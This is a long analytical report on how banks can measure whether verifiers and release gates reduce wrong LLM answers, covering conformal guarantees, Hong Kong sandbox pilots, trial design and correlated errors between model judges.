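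Deleting claims can leave an empty answer, which the guarantee counts as correct. Suppose a system meets a 90% target but 30% of its answers are empty. All the failures are among the other 70%, so one in seven of the answers that customers can read may contain a false claim. In *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that strict targets produced many empty answers, even when the generator had a reference text containing everything it needed. *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes the same trade-off for systems that search several times before answering.

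For a release gate, the more useful target is the error rate among the answers it releases. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) argues that safe abstention requires control of this rate, and *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (2026) lists several methods that provide it. One of them, COIN, works with an upper confidence bound. Kotte's version starts from the strictest threshold and gradually loosens it. At each step it takes the error rate among the calibration answers that the gate would release, adds a margin for bad luck, and stops when the total exceeds the target. The simplest margin is

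√(ln(2 ÷ δ) ÷ 2*n*)

where *n* is the number of released answers and δ is the accepted risk that the certificate is wrong. With 1,000 answers and δ at 10%, the margin is 3.9 percentage points, so the gate can certify a 5% error rate only if it sees 1.1% or less. To certify 1%, it would need about 15,000 answers without a single error. An exact calculation for right-or-wrong answers, of the kind that *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) describes, needs only about 230. At strict targets, Kotte could certify 51 of 716 combinations of model, dataset, score and target with the simplest margin and 80 with the best one.

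Most of the failures had a more basic cause than the margin. Even a perfect verifier, which holds only wrong answers, has to hold at least

(*p* − target) ÷ (1 − target)

of all answers. To get from 5% to 1%, the minimum is 4%. The verifier in the first example held 13.5% and still only reached 1.2%. In Kotte's tests, the error rates were much higher. A model with 72 billion parameters, picking out names in news text, had an error rate of 24% and would have had to withhold at least 15.6% of its outputs to reach 10%. A model with 3 billion parameters would have had to withhold 35.6%. A bank can work out this minimum from a sample of checked answers before it buys anything.

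### When the guarantee stops holding

The promised error rate is an average, so the rate for one kind of question can be much higher. If 900 routine answers have an error rate of 6% and 100 difficult ones have an error rate of 40%, the overall rate is 9.4%, which meets a 10% target. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* reports that, after a moderate change in the mix of questions, a single threshold for all questions missed the target for at least one group in 47% of trials. A bank could set a separate threshold for mortgage questions, for example, but it would need enough checked mortgage answers to calibrate it.

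The average also covers all the calibration sets the bank might have drawn, but the bank has only one. When Mohri and Hashimoto repeatedly split their 50 inputs in half, the share of correct answers varied between splits with a standard deviation of about nine percentage points. Much of that variation is presumably noise from testing on only 25 answers at a time, but a bank with a small calibration set could still fall well below its target.

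The assumption most likely to fail is that new questions resemble the old ones. Kotte calibrated thresholds on one dataset and used them on another where the model's error rate was above the target. The gate missed its target in 14 of 16 such transfers. Adjusting the threshold after each answer did not fix this, although it worked well when conditions changed gradually, cutting the share of violations from 60% to 4%. Kotte also tested a monitor that received feedback on whether every answer was right, including the withheld ones, which a bank would have only if people checked everything. The monitor avoided false certificates by certifying none of the 16 transfers.

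Changing the generator can break the guarantee. Chen, Chen and colleagues calibrated thresholds on claims written by GPT-4, then applied them to claims from smaller open models. The share of fully correct answers fell below the target, most clearly on mathematics. It also dropped sharply when they replaced some true claims with plausible false ones. Adding enough similar false claims to the calibration set brought the share back to the target, but left many more answers empty. The scores didn't separate the false claims from the true ones, so the only safe threshold removed both. *Two-Sided Conformal Evidence Sets for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) makes the related point that a stricter threshold can't make up for an unreliable scorer.

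In the same experiments, an entailment model with 184 million parameters scored claims for the filter as well as much larger language models did. Chen, Chen and colleagues report that it used less than a hundredth of the computation of a large model. Their figures for a single run imply about a thirtieth, so the first estimate may include running the language model several times.

### What EY's targets would require

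In a January 2026 paper, Shoeibi and colleagues suggest limits on unsupported claims for three of EY's lines of work: fewer than 1 per 1,000 outputs in audit, up to 5 in tax and up to 10 in consulting. These limits are targets from a table labelled "hypothetical", and the paper reports no measured rates to compare them with.

Rearranging the residual-error formula gives the catch rate that each target *r* demands:

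*c* = 1 − *r*(1 − *p*)(1 − *f*) ÷ [*p*(1 − *r*)]

The table assumes a false-alarm rate of 10% and, generously, one unsupported claim in each wrong output.

| Target per 1,000 released outputs | 10% of outputs wrong before checking | 5% wrong | 1% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit: 1 | 99.2% | 98.3% | 91.1% |
| Tax: 5 | 95.9% | 91.4% | 55.2% |
| Consulting: 10 | 91.8% | 82.7% | Met without a verifier |

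The consulting target looks attainable with a good generator and a decent verifier, but the audit target doesn't look attainable with the small verifiers tested so far. Even if only 1% of the generator's outputs were wrong, the verifier would have to catch more than 90% of those errors to meet the audit target, and the commercial verifiers caught about two-thirds of unsupported claims.

Longer outputs make the target even harder to meet, because EY counts individual claims. If each audit memo contains 20 claims and 1% of claims are unsupported, 1,000 memos contain 200 unsupported claims. To leave fewer than one, the verifier has to catch more than 99.5% of them.

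Some models already reach catch rates that high on some tasks. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott (2026), in a paper that shares the title *Verifying the Verifiers* with the ClearCheck study, measured how well language models detect errors in economic policy research. Codex 5.6 Sol, a leading general-purpose model rather than a small verifier, caught 99% in July 2026, while the best models eighteen months earlier caught about 30%. The 99% applies to cases with a single error and doesn't account for false alarms, which they measured with a different model. Still, catch rates have risen so fast that it would be rash to call EY's audit target impossible.

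EY would also struggle to prove that it had met the target. Reviewers would have to check about 3,000 released outputs and find no unsupported claims to be 95% confident that fewer than 1 in 1,000 outputs contains one.

### Withholding errors or correcting them

A check that only withholds outputs can raise the accuracy of what it releases without producing any more correct answers. InfoQ's *LLM Reliability Layers Under Test* (November 2026) describes a benchmark of six reliability layers on a record-extraction task. Voting between several outputs and asking the model to correct itself only withheld doubtful records and did not recover accuracy. Fixed rules and lookups did better than paid models, and the quality of the first extraction limited how many good records the system could deliver.

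An invented example illustrates that limit. A model extracts 1,000 records and gets 850 right. A verifier with an 80% catch rate and a 10% false-alarm rate releases 795 records, of which 765 are right. Accuracy rises from 85% to 96%, but the firm has 85 fewer correct records. It has to process the other 205 by hand or do without them. InfoQ therefore recommends tracking yield as well as accuracy, and fixing the extraction before adding more checks.

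*Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking* (Vladika, Domres and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that corrects medical answers instead of withholding them, to avoid that loss. GPT-4o writes an answer from treatment guidelines and splits it into single facts, with a median of seven per answer. For each fact, the system retrieves seven new passages, and GPT-4o judges the fact true or false. GPT-4o rewrites the false facts, checks them again up to three times, and then rewrites the whole answer.

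People with medical training evaluated the results on 215 questions in four sets.

| Question set | Questions | Catch rate for wrong facts | False-alarm rate | Answers improved | Answers made worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prostate cancer, used to tune the prompts | 50 | 78% | 4% | 20% | 8% |
| Prostate and breast cancer | 60 | 47% | 0% | 10% | 0% |
| Real tumour-board cases | 40 | 46% | 1% | 50% | 7.5% |
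| Neurology | 65 | 52% | 0% | 7.7% | 3% |

Of the 215 answers, these percentages mean about 41 improved and about 9 got worse. That is a real gain, but the catch rate was 78% only on the questions the researchers had used to refine their instructions. It was about half on the other three sets.

Answers improved in half of the tumour-board cases, in which a panel of specialists discusses a patient's treatment, compared with 10% of answers in the second set. Harder questions plausibly leave more to correct. But one supervised evaluator judged the tumour-board cases, while four physicians independently judged the second set.

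The paper's abstract also gives a hallucination detection rate of up to 80%, but that figure is for MedGemma 27B on the tuning questions. The main GPT-4o system detected 50%, 38%, 25% and 0% of hallucinations in the four sets, counted separately from other inaccuracies. Those rates are based on very few cases. In the first set, only about 1% of the 428 facts, or roughly four, were hallucinations.

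Adding worked examples to the prompt had much the same effect as lowering the threshold for flagging a fact as wrong. With no examples, GPT-4o caught only 44% of the wrong facts, but 95% of the facts it flagged were wrong. With four examples, it caught 78% of the wrong facts, but 61% of its flags were correct. Vladika and colleagues chose the four-example prompt, reasoning that the rewriting step could discard false alarms.

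Rewriting sometimes turned false alarms into errors. In the tumour-board cases, 17% of the correct facts that the system wrongly flagged became false when it rewrote them. For MedGemma on the tuning questions, the figure was 44%. A gate that only withholds answers doesn't create errors this way.

If the generator is already good, rewriting correct answers by mistake could cancel the benefit. Suppose, for the bank's 10,000 answers, that rewriting fixes 90% of the wrong answers it receives and spoils 10% of the correct ones, with no second check. An initial error rate of 5% then falls to 2.4%, but an initial rate of 1% rises to 1.3%, because the system rewrites 990 correct answers and spoils 99 of them. A second check would catch some of those, though repeated redrafting is also risky. The medical system had a far lower false-alarm rate than in this example, which is probably why it helped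 overall. It also used about ten times as many tokens as writing the answer alone.

The simpler method of asking a model to criticise and revise its own answer sometimes worked better than fact-checking. On an automated test of adherence to medical guidelines, self-criticism raised GPT-4o's score from 25.4 to 28.3, while fact-checking raised it to 26.5. For Llama 3.2 3B, a much smaller model, fact-checking added 4.4 points and self-criticism added 0.8. GPT-4o graded all the answers, including its own, so the comparison for Llama is perhaps more reliable.

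The consulting firm McKinsey leaves the correction to a person. *Detecting AI Mistakes Before They Reach the Client* describes a checker that Rossignol and Luo developed at MIT with McKinsey staff. An LLM judge compares each claim in a document with its cited sources, searches the web if those sources are thin or out of date, and marks doubtful passages. The consultant sees the type of error, the evidence and a suggested fix. Rossignol and Luo also tried HHEM, which caught many errors but couldn't identify their type, and cheaper classifiers, which caught only half of the hallucinations.

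Rossignol and Luo report 100% precision (every flag was right), an F1 of 81.3% and no missed errors on an internal test set of unstated size. These figures can't all describe the same run. With perfect precision, an F1 of 81.3% implies that the checker caught about 68% of errors, while catching every error would give an F1 of 100%. If the catch rate is 68% and there are no false alarms, the checker would cut a 5% error rate to 1.6% and flag only 3.4% of documents, which would be worthwhile for the consultants. Rossignol and Luo also report that it saves five minutes per source review, but they give no error rate for the documents that clients received before and after McKinsey adopted it.

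## What have pilots in financial services shown?

Pilots in banking have shown that generative AI can save staff a lot of time, but not yet how much a verifier reduces wrong answers. Hong Kong is a good place to look for that evidence because its banking supervisor has run two rounds of trials, made automated checking a theme of the second, and selected a project for the third that works like a release gate.

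### How Hong Kong's first cohort tackled hallucinations

The Hong Kong Monetary Authority (HKMA), which supervises the territory's banks, runs the GenA.I. Sandbox with Cyberport, a technology hub. Banks in the sandbox test generative AI on shared computers and get feedback from the HKMA. *Responsible Innovation with GenA.I. in the Banking Industry*, which the HKMA released in October 2025, describes the first cohort of 15 projects from 10 banks, chosen from more than 40 proposals. The banks' uses of AI included drafting reports of suspicious transactions, assessing loan applications and answering customers' questions.

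Many of the measures against hallucination were instructions to the generator. One kind of prompt required the model to answer only from a factsheet and then list the sentences that supported its answer. Another supplied a fixed apology, with a phone number, for questions that the bank's text didn't cover. A third had the model rate its own confidence and withhold its answer unless the rating was high. One bank also wrote a "grounding check" into its website chatbot's prompt, along with a list of the bank's services and rules for refusing questions about anything else.

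These instructions are easy to add and probably help, but they leave the generator to check its own work. In the earlier example about repaying a loan, a generator that misread the terms could quote the right sentence and still tell the customer that the fee disappears. HKMA says prompting mitigates hallucinations but does not guarantee their absence, and reports that banks saw a need for RAG and fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples) as well in high-stakes uses.

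Some chatbots also cited a document and paragraph for each answer so that customers and staff could check the answer. That works only if they open the document. A citation can point to a passage that doesn't support the claim, which is why the tests of legal research tools described earlier counted such citations as hallucinations.

One bank made its chatbot less random by lowering the temperature, a setting that controls how often a model picks less likely words, to between 0.1 and 0.3. This helps when an error comes from picking an unlikely word, but if the model's most likely answer is wrong, a low temperature makes it give that answer more consistently.

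One bank took a more promising approach. It found that the names of its products and services in the training data confused the model, so it trained the model to write placeholders and filled them in from a live database. Because the model doesn't write the product names and values itself, it can't misspell or misquote them, though it could presumably still write the wrong placeholder.

A project on customer checks came closest to using a release gate. A model had to decide whether a piece of information referred to the bank's customer or to somebody else, and it could also answer "Not Sure". It used "Not Sure" badly because it had seen too few ambiguous cases in training. The bank therefore added a threshold on the model's uncertainty and sent doubtful cases to compliance staff, whose decisions then helped to refine the model. HKMA does not report how many cases went to staff or how many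 mistakes remained among the rest, so readers cannot judge how well this worked.

The first cohort used LLM judges to compare models during development, not to hold back answers. In one project, a bank trained a 7-billion-parameter model to find investment opportunities in financial news. A larger model compared successive versions on 500 articles, scoring the logic of their arguments and the range of industries they covered. It preferred the final version to the previous one in about 70% of cases on both criteria. Neither score measures whether the claims are true, and a model that invented a link between a news story and an industry might score higher on coverage. The bank also calculated a "hit rate" using a large model's analysis as the reference, so a mistake that both models made would count as a hit.

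HKMA's *Opening Remarks at GenA.I. Symposium* (2025) summed up these methods as an "Anti-Hallucination Curriculum" made up of RAG (the reading list), prompts that demand citations (the exam instructions), and fine-tuning (the feedback). The curriculum did not include a separate check of each answer before release. At the same event, HKMA introduced a pilot chatbot, which draws on the sandbox's findings, to explore whether limiting a model to a fixed body of knowledge can reduce hallucinations. HKMA did not publish an error rate for the chatbot with the announcement.

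### What the first cohort measured

The main results were time savings. Preparing suspicious-transaction reports and case narratives took 30% to 80% less time, and processing time for one kind of memo fell from a day to about five minutes. Users rated 86% of outputs favourably and considered more than 70% of the credit assessments valuable as references.

HKMA describes the measures against hallucination as "verified", but its chapters on hallucination and business results give no error rate from before or after any measure was applied. Its list of example metrics for chatbots includes "hallucination rate", defined as how often responses contain fabricated or unverifiable information. This definition is usable, and a measured rate for even one of the chatbots would have been more informative than all the user ratings.

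An output's rating may not reflect its accuracy. A loan officer may like a clear two-page summary without noticing that it has last year's debt figure, especially if it saved her from opening the file. She may also dislike an accurate summary because it is too long. The 86% therefore doesn't imply that 14% of outputs were wrong, or that at least 86% were right.

Measures of time saved are incomplete unless they include the time spent fixing mistakes. Suppose a report used to take two hours and now takes one, and an error takes ten hours to fix. If one report in 50 contains an extra error, fixing these errors adds an average of 12 minutes per report, and the bank still saves 48 minutes. If one in ten does, it adds an hour per report, and the bank saves no time.

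One project did report a before-and-after comparison. A bank adapted Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, to draft reports of suspected money laundering. The bank compared the drafts with experts' reports using BLEU and ROUGE, two scores from 0 to 1 for how closely one text's wording matches another's. With better prompts alone, both scores stayed below 0.02. After fine-tuning on 1,000 sample reports, both rose above 0.86.

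The model clearly learned to write in the bank's format, but these scores barely reflect the errors that matter most. If a 200-word report copied the expert's wording exactly but changed a transfer of HK$15,000 to HK$150,000, it would still match 199 of the 200 words and score 0.995 on a simple word-overlap measure. An accurate report in different words would score much lower. HKMA concludes that the fine-tuned model is a viable aid for investigators, which may be right, but a count of wrong names, dates and amounts would be better evidence.

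### "A.I. vs. A.I." in the second cohort

The second cohort, with 27 projects from 20 banks, looked more likely to produce evidence about verifiers. HKMA (2025) named "A.I. vs. A.I." as a defining theme of the cohort and gave automated quality checks on AI-generated outputs as an example. Trials were due to start in early 2026.

The HKMA announced in October 2026 that the tests had ended. *香港金管局出台AI监管框架 推动银行业负责任运用AI* (卢, 2026) reports that the HKMA called the results positive and said more than 60% of the projects had explored agentic AI, meaning systems that plan and carry out tasks in several steps. The article includes no error figures. *Hong Kong Unveils AI Framework For Banks As Agentic Applications Gain Traction* (Wong, 2026) reports that the findings also contributed to new guidance for banks on the responsible use of AI.

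Several banks announced their own results, which show that "A.I. vs. A.I." covers quite different things. Ping An Digital Bank's version used AI to catch faked faces in the selfies that customers send to prove their identity. *Ping An Digital Bank Completes HKMA's Second GenA.I. Sandbox Cohort* (2026), the bank's press release carried by LiveNews.co.nz, gives a detection accuracy of over 96%. That figure doesn't measure whether a chatbot quotes the right fee. Even as a measure of fake-face detection, it is hard to interpret without the share of fakes in the test, for the same reason that plain accuracy was misleading for verifiers.

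HSBC also tested deepfake detection and a tool that translates into sign language for deaf customers. *滙豐香港成功試驗兩項針對客戶體驗及防騙能力用例*, an article on the Hong Kong finance site now財經, describes both trials as successful but gives no figures.

ICBC (Asia), the Hong Kong arm of a large Chinese bank, did publish figures for three tools from its work in the second cohort, reported in now財經's *工銀亞洲展示三大智能應用成果*. One spots borrowers who are likely to fall behind, and the bank says it can raise recoveries on high-risk loans above 50%. Another made annual anti-money-laundering reviews more than 60% more efficient. The third is a chatbot that gives traders and risk managers the bank's foreign-exchange swap positions and exposures, cutting the time for a data query from hours to two minutes.

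A verifier could matter a great deal for the traders' chatbot. When a figure takes hours to arrive, a colleague has probably looked at it, but a trader who gets one in two minutes may act on it at once. If the chatbot reports the position for the wrong date, the faster answer only means that the trader makes a mistake sooner. The published results don't include an error rate for the chatbot's answers.

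These banks account for only a few of the 27 projects, and others may have tested checks on generated text. But the published figures don't show that verifiers were effective in Hong Kong's banks, even though the cohort's theme was "A.I. vs. A.I." and its results were positive.

### Hang Seng's AI reviewer

Hong Kong has since widened the programme to insurers, securities firms and pension providers. The HKMA's *First cohort of GenA.I. Sandbox++*, an August 2026 notice, lists 36 projects from 30 institutions, chosen from nearly 100 proposals. The projects focus on AI agents, and some will examine how one AI system can oversee another's actions while it works. Technical trials are due to start later in 2026.

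Hang Seng Bank will test an "AI reviewer" that checks a chatbot's replies before customers receive them, according to now財經's *恒生兩個用例入選金管局GenA.I.沙盒++*. This is close to the arrangement described in earlier sections. The bank aims to make the replies more accurate, better in tone and more compliant with the rules. A second Hang Seng project will use generative AI to check companies' details when they open accounts, with a person making the final decision.

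The reviewer has three jobs, and the results will be hard to interpret unless Hang Seng reports them separately for each job. Suppose it rejects 100 replies out of 1,000, of which 80 are too blunt, 15 leave out a required warning and 5 contain a false claim. Hang Seng could truthfully say that the reviewer improved 10% of replies, but it would have caught a false claim in only one reply in 200. The share of false claims it caught would still be unknown, because nobody would have checked the other 900 replies for ones it missed.

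Both projects will use public or synthetic data in a controlled setting. This protects customers, and the bank can know the right answers to synthetic questions in advance. But synthetic questions tend to be clearer than real ones, and planted errors can be easier to catch, as tests by Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues showed. The trial can therefore show whether the reviewer works at all, but not how many wrong answers it would stop in a normal week.

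In the first cohort, Hang Seng tested AI that extracts details for fraud investigations, again on synthetic cases. now財經 reports that the extracted data matched the reference data by more than 90%. An investigator would also want to know how many reports contained no errors, which this figure doesn't show. If it means that 90% of individual details were right, the share of ten-detail reports without any error could be about 35% or close to 90%, depending on how the errors cluster.

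The reviewer will also slow the chatbot down. One bank in the first cohort found that a 14-billion-parameter model took about half as long as the 32-billion-parameter version and performed about 80% as well. Hang Seng will face a similar choice between speed and performance, and the right choice depends on whether the smaller model misses more errors, raises more false alarms or does worse in some less important way.

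### Who measured what

The table sets out what each trial compared and who reported the result.

| Trial | What the bank tested | Who reported the result | Published result | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money-laundering reports, first cohort | Prompts, then fine-tuning | HKMA, for an unnamed bank | Similarity to experts' text rose from below 0.02 to above 0.86 | Before and after, for wording |
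| Customer checks, first cohort | Uncertainty threshold with human review | HKMA, for an unnamed bank | No rate | None |
| Fraud investigations, first cohort | Extraction of details | Hang Seng | Match of over 90% | Reference data, one version |
| Selfie checks, second cohort | Deepfake detector | Ping An Digital Bank | Accuracy of over 96% | None |
| Traders' chatbot, second cohort | Faster data queries | ICBC (Asia) | Hours cut to two minutes | Before and after, for time |
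| AI reviewer, Sandbox++ | Verifier of chatbot replies | Hang Seng | None yet | None yet |

Only the last of these tested a verifier for generated answers. None of the published results includes a comparison group, a definition of an incident or a count of incidents.

All the figures also come from organisations with an interest in reporting good results. The banks want to look innovative and safe, and their technology partners want customers. Digital Policy Office's *Accelerating A.I. Innovation* describes workshops in the second cohort that bring banks and technology providers together early. This is sensible for development but doesn't provide a neutral tester. HKMA supervises the banks and also promotes their use of AI. Selective reporting is a likelier problem than false figures, since a bank with five measures will put the best one in its press release.

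Singapore's Global AI Assurance Pilot took a different approach in 2025, bringing together 17 organisations that had deployed AI and 16 specialist testers. An outside tester has less reason to choose a measure that makes the system look good, although a testing firm that hopes for repeat business isn't wholly neutral. Hang Seng's trial would be more convincing if someone outside the bank chose the test questions and marked the answers.

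Suppliers may advertise a percentage fall in "hallucination-related incidents". None of the Hong Kong results above includes such a figure, so they offer no published method for calculating one. A bank that sees this claim elsewhere should ask how the supplier defines an incident, how many incidents it counted before and after, and how many answers were given in each period.

The counts matter because incidents are rare. Suppose a supplier announces a 60% fall, based on ten incidents in the quarter before the verifier was introduced and four in the quarter after. If 14 incidents were split at random between two equal quarters, the second would have four or fewer about 9% of the time, so the verifier might have had no effect. The bank may also have bought the verifier because of an unusually bad quarter, in which case the next would probably have been better anyway. And if the bank upgraded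 its generator at the same time, nobody could separate the two effects.

### Running the verifier silently first

A bank can get much better evidence without a large research budget. It should first define a wrong answer, for example as one containing any claim that the bank's current documents contradict or don't support. It should also record harmful omissions separately and grade errors by severity, so that a wrong branch opening time doesn't count the same as a wrong mortgage fee.

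The bank then runs the verifier on real traffic but lets every answer through, and records which answers the gate would have held. Experts check a sample of both kinds. Suppose the assistant writes 100,000 answers in a month:

| Verifier's silent decision | Answers | Checked by experts | Found wrong | Estimated wrong in the month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Would hold | 5,000 | 500 | 150 (30%) | 1,500 |
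| Would release | 95,000 | 1,500 | 15 (1%) | 950 |

The estimated error rate is 2,450 in 100,000, or 2.45%. The catch rate is 1,500 ÷ 2,450, or 61%, and the false-alarm rate is 3,500 ÷ 97,550, or 3.6%.

The raw sample overstates the verifier's catch rate. The verifier had flagged 150 of the 165 wrong answers the experts found, or 91%, but the experts checked one in ten of the flagged answers and only about one in 63 of the others. Each missed error in the sample therefore represents about 63 errors, while each flagged one represents ten. A bank that reviews only the answers its verifier holds would overstate the catch rate even more, because it would never find the errors the verifier missed.

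The catch rate is also less certain than it looks, because it depends heavily on those 15 errors. With 15 errors in 1,500 answers, the true error rate among answers marked for release could plausibly be from about 0.6% to 1.6%. That puts the catch rate between roughly 49% and 74%, even if the estimate for the flagged answers is exact. Any extra checking should therefore go mostly to answers marked for release.

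This stage exposes customers to no more errors than before, since the bank was already releasing these answers. Reviewers will find some harmful mistakes, which the bank should correct with the customers affected. Staff should keep reviewing any answers they already review, such as those about mortgage arrears.

At the end of the pilot, the bank chooses a threshold, tests it on new answers, and then freezes the threshold and the versions of the generator and verifier.

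### Switching the gate on for a random share of traffic

The silent run measures the verifier's performance but not how many errors would reach customers, because staff haven't yet had to handle the answers it would hold. In the example, the gate would send 5,000 drafts to staff. If they corrected every wrong one, only the 950 errors the verifier missed would reach customers, or 0.95% of all questions. If they were rushed and approved half of the wrong drafts, another 750 errors would get through and the rate would be 1.7%.

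A customer who gets an apology instead of an answer may rephrase the question until an answer passes the check, or give up and guess. If the system rewrites held drafts, it may introduce new errors, as the medical system described earlier sometimes did.

The bank can measure all of this by turning the gate on for a random half of its customers and leaving it off for the rest. Both groups should use the same generator and documents over the same weeks, so that an upgrade or a busy period affects them equally. Assigning by customer is better than assigning by answer, because otherwise the same customer could have the gate on for one question and off for the next, which would mix the two groups. The verifier still scores answers in the group without the gate, but the scores don't affect what those customers see.

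The comparison should cover the final answer to every question, whoever wrote it, not only the answers that the gate released. The bank should report how many questions in every 1,000 got a correct answer, a wrong answer or no answer, and how long customers waited.

Experts should mark the answers without knowing which group they came from, what score the verifier gave, or whether a person wrote them. The bank may need to remove greetings and signatures to hide these details. Two experts should mark each answer separately, and a third should settle disagreements. The sample should also include the drafts that the gate held, which would show how much time staff spent on answers that were already correct.

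### How many answers the experts need to check

Let *a* be the error rate without the gate and *b* the rate with it. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, the number of answers to check in each group is roughly

*n* = 7.85 × [*a*(1 − *a*) + *b*(1 − *b*)] ÷ (*a* − *b*)²

| Error rate without the gate | Error rate with the gate | Answers to check in each group |
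|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.5% | 900 |
| 1% | 0.5% | 4,700 |
| 0.1% | 0.05% | 47,000 |

The gate halves the error rate in every row, but the experts' checking work grows about tenfold when errors become ten times rarer. A bank with a very good generator would therefore struggle to prove the value of its verifier this way. In the example with rushed staff, where the rate falls from 2.45% to 1.7%, the experts would need to check about 5,700 answers in each group. If two experts each spent five minutes on every answer, the two groups together would take about 1,900 hours.

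The experts can measure the gate's effect with much less work by checking only the final answers to questions whose first drafts the verifier flagged. The verifier scores the first draft in both groups, and a draft that passes goes to the customer whether or not the gate is on, so the gate can change the outcome only for flagged drafts.

The gate and the rushed staff cut the share of those final answers that are wrong from 30% to 15%. The formula then requires only about 120 answers in each group, which would take 40 hours of work instead of 1,900. Because the verifier flags one draft in 20, the bank would need about 2,400 questions in each group to collect that many.

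This shortcut is safest for the first question in each conversation. After that, the gate may have changed what customers ask, so the flagged questions in the two groups may no longer be comparable. The experts still need to check some unflagged answers to find out how many errors remain, but they can do that once for both groups because the gate doesn't affect those answers.

Checking flagged questions also makes the result less sensitive to the experts' own mistakes. Suppose they catch 90% of wrong answers and mark 1% of correct ones as wrong. Across all traffic, they would measure a true reduction of 31% (from 2.45% to 1.7%) as only 21%, because many of the answers they marked wrong would be correct. Among the flagged questions, they would measure a true reduction of 50% as 48%.

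A bank could instead count incident reports, which need no expert marking. If customers report one error in 20, incidents in the example would fall from about 0.12% of questions to 0.085%. Detecting that drop reliably would take around 116,000 questions in each group. A large bank might have that many, but the gate could also change how readily customers complain. A customer who has just waited for a member of staff may be more annoyed by a wrong answer, or more inclined to trust it.

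A trial of this size can show whether the gate reduces ordinary errors, but not whether it prevents very rare, serious ones. Showing that fewer than one answer in 10,000 contains a ruinous mistake would take about 30,000 checks that found none, ten times EY's audit target. To check for those mistakes, the bank would do better to test the gate on difficult cases written by its experts and report those results separately from the trial on real traffic.

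The bank should write down the whole plan, including the end date, before the trial starts. Otherwise a team that looks at the results every Friday will be tempted to stop the trial in the first week the verifier seems to work.

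## When does one model fail to catch another's mistakes?

Suppose the bank adds a second verifier to its loan assistant, and each verifier alone misses 20 of every 100 wrong answers. If their misses were unrelated, the second would catch 16 of the 20 that got past the first, and four would reach customers. But language models tend to get the same questions wrong, so more than four would get through.

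### Shared mistakes

Let *m* be the share of wrong answers that each verifier misses, and ρ the correlation between their misses. A correlation of 0 means that the misses are unrelated, and 1 means that both verifiers miss exactly the same answers. Then

share that both miss = *m*² + ρ*m*(1 − *m*)

When *m* is 20% and ρ is 0.5, both models miss 4% + 8% = 12%, three times the 4% they would both miss if their misses were unrelated. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) gives a general version of this calculation for two models with different error rates.

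| Share that each verifier misses | Both miss, if unrelated | Both miss, at a correlation of 0.25 | Both miss, at a correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.25% | 1.4% | 2.6% |
| 20% | 4% | 8% | 12% |
| 33% | 11% | 16% | 22% |

Correlation between verifiers' misses increases joint misses by a larger factor when the verifiers are good. If each of two verifiers misses 5% of errors, a correlation of 0.25 makes joint misses almost six times as common as they would be if the misses were independent. If each misses 33%, as the two commercial verifiers described earlier did, the same correlation makes them only one and a half times as common.

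A correlation of 0.25 between two models' errors is realistic. Gorbett and colleagues had 15 open models from five families judge the same true and false statements. After adjusting for the models' tendency to answer yes, they found an average error correlation of about 0.25 between pairs of models.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often two models that are both wrong give the same wrong answer. It uses multiple-choice answers from 71 models on the Helm leaderboard and 349 on a Hugging Face leaderboard. On Helm, two wrong models matched 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had picked randomly among the three wrong options. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, they matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. Models from the same company matched more often. So did more accurate models, even when they came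 from different companies.

Some of this agreement probably comes from the questions, since many have one wrong option that is more tempting than the others. But a bank's customers can also ask questions with tempting wrong answers, so models could agree on mistakes there too.

A judge that relies on its own knowledge will approve a wrong answer if it would have made the same mistake. Suppose a generator gets 100 questions wrong and the judge would get 40 of those wrong itself. If their wrong answers match 60% of the time, the judge approves 24 wrong answers. If each question had three wrong options and the two models picked among them at random, it would approve about 13. Kim and colleagues saw this effect when they used one model's answers, instead of the correct ones, to grade other models. Each judge overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from the same company. It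 also underrated models more accurate than itself, because it marked down right answers to questions it had got wrong.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found a similar bias in the marking of free-text answers. Nine judges marked 39 models on 8,707 questions without seeing the correct answers. The researchers measured how alike each judge and model were from their multiple-choice answers to the same questions:

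similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement here is the agreement expected from two unrelated models with the same accuracies. Judges gave higher marks to models more like themselves, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. For example, the judge Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, even though Llama had scored higher on the multiple-choice version (51%, against 41% for the small Qwen).

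Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models and found that more capable models made more similar mistakes, even across developers. Those models date from 2024 or earlier, but *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) also found overlapping errors. It examined 92 errors that one decision model made when grading medical answers. Three LLM judges repeated the model's wrong verdicts 56% of the time, about twice the 28% expected if their errors were unrelated.

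Labelling errors can't fully explain why models appear to make the same mistakes. They can make models look more alike than they are, because two models that both answer correctly will both be marked wrong if the answer key is wrong. But Gorbett and colleagues still measured a correlation of 0.28 on a set of simple factual statements with almost no labelling errors.

The residual-error formula from earlier needs no extra term for mistakes that the generator and verifier share, as long as the bank measures the catch rate on errors from its own generator. A catch rate measured on another model's errors may be too high.

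### Does a different model family help?

The usual remedy is to choose a verifier from a different developer, but Gorbett and colleagues found that this has limited benefit. With one method of reading the models' judgements from their hidden states, the correlation between errors was 0.36 for models from the same family and 0.26 for models from different families. But the share of false statements that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With a second method, that share was slightly higher for models from different families.

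This is because, in the formula, the joint error rate depends on how often each model is wrong as well as on how correlated their errors are, and switching to a different model family doesn't reduce the individual error rates. The share of false statements that both models accepted ranged from 0.5% to 29% across pairs. A bank should therefore test particular pairs on its own answers, because two models from different companies can still accept many of the same false statements.

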